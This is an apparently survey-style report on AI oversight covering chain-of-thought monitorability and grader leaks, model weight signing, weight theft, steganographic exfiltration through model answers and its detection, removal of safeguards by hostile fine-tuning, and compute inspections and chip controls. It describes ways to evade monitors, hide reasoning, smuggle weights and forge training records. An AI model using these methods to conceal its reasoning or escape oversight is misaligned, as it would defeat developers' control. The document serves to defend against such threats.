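An automated scan can test whether the reasoning is leaking to the grader. It takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning, and has the grader score the attempt again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the grader is probably reading the reasoning. Redwood suggested this check to Anthropic. The check puts no pressure on the model as long as the result goes to engineers and not into the reward.

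Using a monitor to scan the reasoning itself for misconduct needs more care. Baker and colleagues point out that if developers fix only the flaws the monitor catches, the cheats it misses may survive and spread, although they had not seen this happen.

If a scan finds the leak during training, the developer can still fix the grader and go back to a copy of the model saved before the leak. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 after a different fault, in which examples meant to teach a model to admit misconduct had also been teaching it the misconduct. Anthropic corrected the data and restarted training from a point before the fault for the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

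After release, the same finding is less useful. The developer may already have approved the model partly because its reasoning looked harmless, and the monitors it uses to alert staff may rely on that reasoning every day. No archive can recover statements the model never wrote. The developer can withdraw the model, but it may already have trained a successor on the model's transcripts. Anthropic begins training new models on the reasoning of earlier ones, and Redwood notes that OpenAI sometimes does the same, so a habit of concealment could pass to later models. Retraining the original model would not fix a successor that had already learned from it, and a new training run that started from the same transcripts could bring the habit back.

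Prevention means removing the reasoning before an attempt reaches any grader. Redwood suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, with nobody responsible for checking them all. Removing the reasoning in one shared piece of software would protect every task without relying on each group to remember. A scan would still be useful if someone bypassed that software or it failed.

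Training can affect Claude's private reasoning indirectly even if graders never see it. Claude sometimes reasons in its visible answer, which graders have to see, and what it learns there can carry over to its private reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this has done more than the accidental leaks to make Claude's reasoning less revealing. OpenAI's models may have the same problem, so Redwood warns against focusing too much on leaks.

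Developers therefore also need to test the reasoning itself and compare the results with those of earlier models. OpenAI has published much of its monitorability test suite and added results for models as far back as o3. Starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also reports how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. Current models are poor at this, which is reassuring, but OpenAI warns that direct pressure in training could make the reasoning less informative.

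*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* proposes a more active remedy, adding a reward meant to keep the reasoning informative. In its experiments, the reward preserved the monitor's accuracy and prevented or substantially reduced cheating. But using it would mean deliberately training on the chain of thought, so a developer would need an independent measure of cheating, as in the 2025 experiment, to know whether the reasoning had become more honest or only looked that way.

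## Model weights: alteration, theft and public release

A model's answers, reasoning and test scores all come from its weights, so an overseer who can't verify the weights can't be sure of much else about the model. An intruder may alter the stored files, or copy them and leave the originals untouched. A developer may also publish the weights, which lets anyone alter their own copy. A company can repair an altered file, but it can't recall a stolen copy or inspect a published one, so these problems need quite different protection.

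### Checking stored weights before loading them

The weights of a large model are a set of big files, which people copy many times between the training run and the machines that answer users. Somebody with access to one of those copies could swap a file. In June 2025 OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for the security of open-source software, announced a common way to detect this, the Model Signing specification. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* and *model-signing 1.1.1*, which describes the accompanying software, explain the steps:

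1. The developer hashes every file in the model and lists each file's path beside its hash. This list is called a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest and publishes the signature with the model.
3. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
4. The software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

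Checking the signer matters as much as checking the files, because an attacker could replace the weights, make a matching manifest and sign it under another name. IBM's instructions for its own models therefore have the user specify the expected signer's identity. IBM still calls the feature experimental, but Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

Model signing easily passes the timing test from nuclear safeguards, because the software finds the alteration before anyone uses the model. The operator can then delete the altered file and replace it with a clean copy, if one exists somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

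It also depends on operators running the check. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a 2-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. Operators may tolerate that delay for a new release but be tempted to skip the check when a service is down. Several machines can share the work, since each file has its own hash.

A valid signature doesn't show that the model is the current version. An attacker could reinstall an old release that the developer had withdrawn for a safety fault, and its signature would still be valid. Checking the signature when the model loads also misses later changes to the weights in the server's memory, which is one reason to run important models on trusted hardware.

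The most serious gap in signing is that it can't detect a fault already in the model. Suppose a supplier of training data slips in examples that teach a coding model to write insecure programs whenever a certain bank's name appears. If the developer doesn't notice and signs the finished model, every later check will correctly show that the files haven't changed, even though they contain the backdoor.

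Finding such a backdoor requires testing the model or examining how the developer made it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the project's issue tracker, ralphbean distinguishes the signature from a statement of how the model was built and an inventory of its datasets and components. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific software, proposed extending the manifest to datasets, so that people could look up which models had been trained on a poisoned one. That would make clean-up much faster, but only after someone had discovered the poisoning.

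### Theft and the five security levels

Copying model weights does not change their hashes, so the owner may never learn of a theft. If the owner does find out, a lockdown like OpenAI's in July 2026 can affect only the copies the owner still holds.

The usual scale for protection against theft is the five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND. The report also lists 38 distinct routes of attack, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) summarise the levels by the attackers each should stop.

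| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The best of those organisations when the target is a top priority |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

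The objection to the exact security level is reasonable, but Anthropic's own account gives little support for a much higher one. In its August risk report, the company conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who exploit previously unknown flaws. It added that no other frontier developer had good enough security for such models either.

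Anthropic introduced its current standard of protection, ASL-3, in May 2025, with security measures aimed at thieves who don't work for a state. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's revised policy commits it to at least this standard for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Stronger protection is still mostly at the planning stage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand the most capable states, had its first revision published only in May 2026.

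An overseer should therefore assume for now that a determined major state could obtain the weights of a leading American model. This matters for any agreement that relies on a company's ability to switch off its model.

### Making a copy take months

Model weights are very large, which helps the defender. Copying a 2-terabyte model out over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second would take about 4.4 hours. If the company limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 200 days.

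The limit is a form of tamper resistance, but it mainly gives staff time to detect a theft. If they review outgoing traffic every week and need three days to confirm a leak and cut it off, the thief has at most ten days and can take at most 100 gigabytes, or 5% of the model. At the faster rate, the thief would finish long before the first review.

Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included such limits and a rule that two people must approve sensitive actions. In a May 2025 passage quoted by the site AI for Less Suffering, the company said it expected eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be "very difficult", even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

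The 200-day figure is optimistic. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a thief willing to accept a somewhat worse model could compress each one to 4 bits, as Schnabl and colleagues did for their audit. The copy would then be a quarter of the size and take 50 days to smuggle out. A weekly review would still take place before the transfer finished, but a yearly audit might not.

The limit also has to apply to the whole data centre. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 2-terabyte model, each server would have to send only 200 megabytes, which takes less than two seconds at 1 gigabit a second. No human could respond in time, and each server's transfer might stay below even a seemingly strict per-machine limit.

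Network limits don't stop someone from carrying weights out on a physical device. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and a FAR.AI talk, *Security*, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker expects this to become less common as companies confine the weights to data centres.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A server that answers the public can't have a very low limit on outgoing data. A large provider sends out far more than ten gigabytes of plain text, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens, every day. An attacker who controls the server could hide the weights in the answers. For example, where either "fine" or "good" would fit, the server might output "fine" to send a 0 and "good" to send a 1. The user would see nothing odd, but an accomplice could collect the answers and recover the weights.

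Rinberg and colleagues exploit the fact that a model's choice of words is only apparently random. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token. Their method works like this:

1. A machine outside the server's control records every prompt, answer and seed in a tamper-evident log.
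2. A separate verification server reruns a random sample of the entries.
3. It compares each token that the first server sent with the one that the seed called for.
4. The security team investigates if the differences are larger than chance would explain.

The rerun takes less computing time than the original because the verification server already has the whole answer and can check every position in one pass instead of generating it one token at a time.

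Honest servers also produce some mismatches. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding and can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. The verification server therefore estimates how likely an honest server was to produce each token, given rounding errors, and treats a token as more dangerous if it was also far down the model's list of candidates.

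This limits how much data an attacker can send without being flagged. The attacker can send nothing at a position where the verification server would accept only one token, and one bit where it would accept two. The sum of these amounts over an answer is the most the attacker can leak in it, whatever encoding they use.

Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. Hidden data could make up less than 0.5% of the traffic from the largest model. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through answers totaling a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

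The paper is inconsistent about the false alarm rate. The abstract gives a rate below 1%, and the list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a provider that checked a billion tokens a day would get up to 10 million false alarms a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. People couldn't investigate even 100,000 alarms a day one by one, so the provider has to combine the evidence, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the method to each provider.

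### Adding up weak evidence

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, supply such a method. In their tests, between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, so an alarm for every mismatch would be useless. They count an answer as suspicious only if it has a mismatch where the seed's choice won by a clear margin, which rounding errors seldom explain. The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1, and multiplies it after each answer by

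1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 for a suspicious answer and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers look suspicious, and λ sets how strongly each answer counts.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If the server is honest, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By a theorem from 1939, the chance that it ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Four suspicious answers in a row would take it past 200.

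The real monitor adjusts λ as it runs and averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a clear margin. The chance that an honest server ever sets off the alarm is at most 1%, even allowing for errors in estimating q.

The researchers simulated 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each of four models. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. They also turned the earlier classification into a simple rule that sounds the alarm at the first token in the most dangerous class. That rule missed all of these attacks and raised a false alarm on the honest server every time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed such a rule, but it shows how badly a reasonable-looking alarm can perform.

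An attacker who knows the seed can hide much better by sending data only where honest mismatches are common. On the model Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers already contained many odd mismatches, it failed to detect even a leak of 0.030 bits per token.

Sending 2 terabytes at 0.03 bits per token would take about 530 trillion tokens. Compromised servers producing a trillion tokens a day would need almost a year and a half to do this, by which time the model might well be out of date. But a 256-bit cryptographic key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen ordinary answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks can still expose small secrets. A company should therefore keep its signing keys off these servers.

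Both methods assume that the attacker cannot edit the log, predict which answers the verification server will sample, take over that server or use some other channel. The monitor's guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts and the software have not changed since the researchers measured honest behaviour, so a software update requires a new measurement.

Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme detects hidden messages but doesn't prevent theft. A provider could get closer to prevention by holding back each answer until the verification server approved it, but users would wait longer and the provider would have to check every answer instead of a sample.

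None of this stops a competitor from copying a model's capabilities without taking its weights. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber-defence agency CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had trained on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports. In such a campaign, no weights leave the data centre and every answer is genuine. Know-how is even harder to confine. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some techniques.

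### Safeguards that have to survive further training

Someone who downloads published weights can run them without filters, keep no logs and train the model further. No overseer sees any of this, and the developer can't roll back the copies. A signature still helps honest users confirm that they have the original, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using a different version. The only protection left is whatever the developer has built into the weights.

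Most models refuse dangerous requests because developers taught them to late in training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can undo this. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), even the best methods for adding safeguards at that stage have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

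TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), was an early attempt to make safeguards harder to remove. It simulated attacks during training and adjusted the model to make them less effective. The researchers tested its biological safeguards against 26 attack set-ups and its chemical and cybersecurity safeguards against 24 each, usually with 500 steps. They took the results as evidence that the problem was tractable, but acknowledged that protection varied when an attack differed from those used in training.

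Later tests gave less favorable results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, some of them accidental. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests.

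Every model failed at least one test badly, scoring above 0.74. The next table compares three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. CRL is a newer safeguard designed to disrupt the model's internal handling of harmful requests.

| Version | Worst harm score after tampering | Share of general knowledge questions correct before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| No added safeguard | 0.88 | About 45% |
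| CRL | 0.87 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | About 18% |

TAR reduced the harm but made the model nearly useless. The model scored poorly on knowledge mostly because its answers were wrong, and partly because it ignored the requested answer format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR from scratch to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

Some safeguards worked against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. One of them cut the harm score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such protection could be useful against accidents, since even well-meant fine-tuning often erodes a model's refusals, but it offers little against a deliberate attack. Most of the models tested had 8 billion weights or fewer, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave no sign that larger models are harder to tamper with.

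### Leaving the knowledge out

TamperBench tested whether models would refuse. A different approach is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material, so that an attacker has no hidden knowledge to uncover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*, using harmless questions related to biological weapons as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

Their filter first searched each training document for terms from a list of suspect words. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the lighter version of the filter, a small AI classifier selected which of the remaining documents for the last phase of training to keep. The stricter version removed them all. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

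They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated subjects and much worse on the biology questions. They stayed substantially worse during fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training had lasted. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either.

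The filter fails if a user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could. Adding a second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both supplied passages and fine-tuning. The researchers argue that a model that needs the passage supplied may add little, because someone who can find the right passage can also read it. That is plausible for a single fact, but less convincing for a capable model that can combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner.

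The 10,000 steps also cost little to run. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but estimates that the computing for one of these attacks costs about $50. The attacker also needs the text and the skill to use it, which may be harder to obtain. Still, by the usual measure of skill, time and money, the best published result shows resistance to attacks with a very small budget.

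Even that result is now in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in short tests on the same models, the filtered version's advantage could largely vanish after a little preparation by the attacker. A model that lacks certain knowledge may therefore still learn it quickly. Filtering is worth doing because it costs little and withstands casual tampering, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to make a dangerous model safe to release.

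### The case for publishing weights anyway

Open models benefit oversight as well as business. Independent researchers can test them without a company's permission, which is why so much of the evidence on tampering comes from Llama and Qwen. A user can hash the weights to check that nobody has replaced the model, whereas the customer of a hosted service has to trust the provider. Hugging Face needed an open model to analyse its logs after the July 2026 intrusion. Open release also keeps a few companies from controlling who may use the technology.

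A developer that withholds its weights may also achieve little if others publish comparable models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare for what open models will be able to do.

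However, a mistaken public release can't be undone. In the timing test, the response time after publication is effectively infinite, so earlier detection can't help. If somebody discovers a month later that a modified copy gives serious help with a biological weapon, the developer can use that discovery only when deciding on the next release.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a middle path in which developers publish weights with safeguards built into the model, and acknowledges that the methods are still early. The results from TamperBench suggest a stricter rule, which is to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and judge whether the model would be acceptable without them. Most of today's smaller models probably would be, so the benefits favour releasing them. If a model wouldn't be acceptable without safeguards, those available in 2026 aren't strong enough to justify releasing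 it.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as it could and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats hostile fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing the worst case.

Such a test covers only the attacks known at the time. Rosati and colleagues published their result 14 months after *Deep Ignorance*, and it applied to models that anyone could already have downloaded. A developer that relies on testing before release should therefore leave a wide margin below the danger threshold, to allow for better attacks later.

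## Accounting for computing power: inspected logs and self-enforcing chips

Nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights have spread, so several researchers propose controlling which models anyone may train. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and usually several months. The chips are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a few factories, which makes them much easier to count than copies of a file.

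*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI in this way. Four would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. For scale, an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

An overseer could enforce such a limit with evidence, by inspecting records of what the chips have done. It could also use resistance and response, by requiring chips that block use beyond the limit or disable themselves when somebody opens them.

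### Snapshots and training records

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out a plan for inspections. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It runs as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip pauses it and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash of it, which the owner shouldn't be able to change.
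2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights saved along the way. It gives the inspectors hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner has to identify the run that produced it. The owner then loads the full record into a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection.
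5. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. If they match closely enough, the inspectors accept the record and use it to check whether the run followed the rules.

The inspectors never see the owner's data or weights, because only the results of the checks leave the cluster. The snapshots have to come at random times, because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just while each one was taken.

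Step 5 is the least certain. Rounding differences rule out an exact match, so a forged record only has to match approximately. Researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the test by 2023. Shavit describes two simple tricks. An owner could claim that a snapshot shows only the random numbers that training starts from, or declare one long run as several short ones. Both become much harder if every run has to start from numbers that a known formula generates from a short seed. Shavit also suggests logging a hash of the planned training data in advance, so that a forger would have to commit to a false record before knowing which weights the chip would capture. But Shavit had no provably secure method and left that to later research.

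Another difficulty is that AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit knew of no straightforward way for a chip to detect whether it was training a neural network, so some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way.

### How many chips to sample

Suppose 5% of an owner's chips took part in a hidden run, and any of them would reveal it if inspected. The chance that 60 random samples include at least one is

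1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95.4%

If only 0.1% of the chips took part in a run, a random sample of 60 has a 5.8% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of including at least one of them, and inspectors would need about 3,000 samples to reach 95%. The total number of chips affects this chance only through the share that took part. A run on 5,000 chips uses 5% of a fleet of 100,000 but 0.1% of a fleet of five million.

A chip reveals the run only if it took a snapshot while the run was under way. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in a 30-day run would have at least one from that run, but only 39% of those in a five-day run would. In the 5% example, sampling 60 chips would detect the 30-day run 94.6% of the time and the five-day run about 70% of the time.

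Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample each year for a 90% chance of finding a training run within 30 days of its end. The table assumes the owner spreads the run over a year to use as few chips as possible. The last two rows are projections for larger versions of Chinchilla.

| Run to be detected | Operations | H100s needed for a year | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
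|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion weights | 10²⁵ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion weights | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting runs of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The stock has since grown, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips, which would raise the estimate to about 470 inspectors. That is still a small organisation for a task of this importance, though it would be far too small to detect runs of 10²³ operations.

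### Chips missing from the directory

Inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about, so an owner with enough undeclared chips could ignore the whole system. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the first part of any agreement to fail as dangerous models require less computing power.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, but that around a million might stay unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also isn't enough to locate it. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house about 15% of the total, although it looked only for large sites.

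Satellites can help find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs heavy cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates come from one satellite study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They do not account for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried to hide them.

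New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. An international body could record each chip as it leaves the factory and hold the last declared owner responsible if the chip disappears.

### Power meters, network taps and people

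Mauricio Baker, who wrote the comparison with nuclear arms control, has since studied the technical options with a larger group. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how states use thousands of AI chips over several months: security features on the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors for power and other physical signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

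Power data can expose a job that took suspiciously long. Suppose a company declares a training run that should occupy 20,000 chips for 60 days, but the meters show that the chips were under heavy load for 80. The company would have to explain what the chips did in the extra 20 days, which amount to 400,000 chip-days, enough for up to 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

With this method, as with plutonium accounting at a large plant, a small percentage error can hide a large quantity. A 5% error in the accounts of a 200,000-chip data centre could conceal the work of 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend the method only where some undeclared use is tolerable. More sensors would reduce the error, but fitting one to every data-centre chip could require making and installing millions.

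A network tap records what travels along a cable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes "digital perimeters" that commit a data centre to a fixed record of its traffic. The think tank IAPS explains in its summary of the same title that the report uses pessimistic technical and political assumptions to make its conclusions more robust.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a perimeter. A device on every cable in or out of the data centre hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner keeps the contents and must submit them to a secure checking facility if the inspectors ask. If the owner has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

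Rival states would each suspect the other of bugging such a device. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a jointly trusted processor by putting optical splitters in the cables. A splitter sends the same light to both parties, so the owner can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are correct. Their device also resends the traffic on a fixed schedule, so nobody can hide a message in the timing.

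Messages hidden in the model's answers are harder to stop. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The tap also doesn't prevent secret training inside the data centre. It makes the results harder to remove, but only if guards stop people from carrying them out on a drive.

Sensors, taps and chips all need protection from the owner, who has physical access to them every day. Baker and colleagues suggest sealed enclosures, with inspectors opening a random sample to look for tampering. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining signed reports from the equipment with tamper-evident cameras and logs of who entered the room. To hide tampering, an owner would then have to falsify several records and keep them consistent.

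People who work on AI projects are the cheapest source of evidence of violations, and the only one ready now. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models, and any of them might have reported a violation. But a government could use a much smaller, carefully vetted team, and will need even fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Chips that refuse

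A chip that enforces the limit itself would work even in a building no inspector knows about. The most ambitious version is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it in the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency.

According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count operations, check for a licence and stop work that broke an agreed rule. It could also prove to an outsider that the chip had stayed within the rules without disclosing the owner's data. Opening the box could erase the keys that the chip needs to run, much as opening a payment terminal erases its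 stored keys.

A limit on a training run applies to thousands of chips together, so a supervising processor that monitored only its own chip couldn't enforce it. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore includes encrypted connections for forming clusters, along with the supervising processor and the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider both building this equipment into new chips and adding it to existing ones.

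Offline licensing is simpler. The chip slows down sharply unless it regularly receives a signed licence, which somebody could deliver on a memory stick. The length of the licence determines how much computing a stolen or hidden chip can still do. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s with seven days left on its licences could perform at most 6 × 10²⁴ operations before they expired. With 30 days left, it could perform up to 2.6 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the limit in two of the four proposals that set one.

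### What exists so far

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls FlexHEGs conceptual, and most of the other equipment is also at an early stage. A group listed in the PL Network directory has raised seed funding for chips that disable themselves after a violation, and says it has demonstrated prototypes. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h.

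Smaller sealed computers are already on sale. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* advertises a server certified to FIPS 140-2 Level 4, the highest level of that standard. AI servers are harder to seal because they give off so much heat. An H100 site needs about a kilowatt per chip, so an enclosure for eight chips would have to release about eight kilowatts of heat without leaving an opening for a probe.

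Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their network device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, since the parts are comparatively cheap. They haven't yet tested the design in hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They point to existing network equipment that runs at such speeds, so the gap looks more like an engineering problem than a fundamental one.

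Security features built into the main chip would take longest to introduce, because they require a new chip design and owners would then have to replace their old chips. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate the cost of replacing chips early at $120 billion, based on four million H100s at $30,000 each.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The measure closest to becoming law is much more modest, since it concerns only where chips are, not what they do. To check a chip's location, a server at a known place can send it a random number, which the chip signs and returns. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and therefore outside mainland China, because the signal travels both ways and can't go faster than light. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up.

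The location check depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Somebody who extracted the key could answer the server's requests from a laptop nearby while the chip worked in another country. The check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. For example, a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require such checks, or other ways to detect smuggling, for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives responding to the technical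 questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing.

Support for the bill grew in November after spying allegations involving Nvidia. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) listed three chip measures that Congress might add to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach the measures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

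*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". The department could choose location signals, but it could also settle for periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits need not be random, and that a customer who knows the date can rearrange the chips beforehand. The criticism is sound, and the department could address it in its own rules without a change to the law.

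The Act would produce evidence of smuggling, but the passage Rehman quotes does not require smuggled chips to stop working. The Act could still help with limits on training by providing much of the directory that Shavit's inspectors would need. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

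### Hardware in its owner's hands

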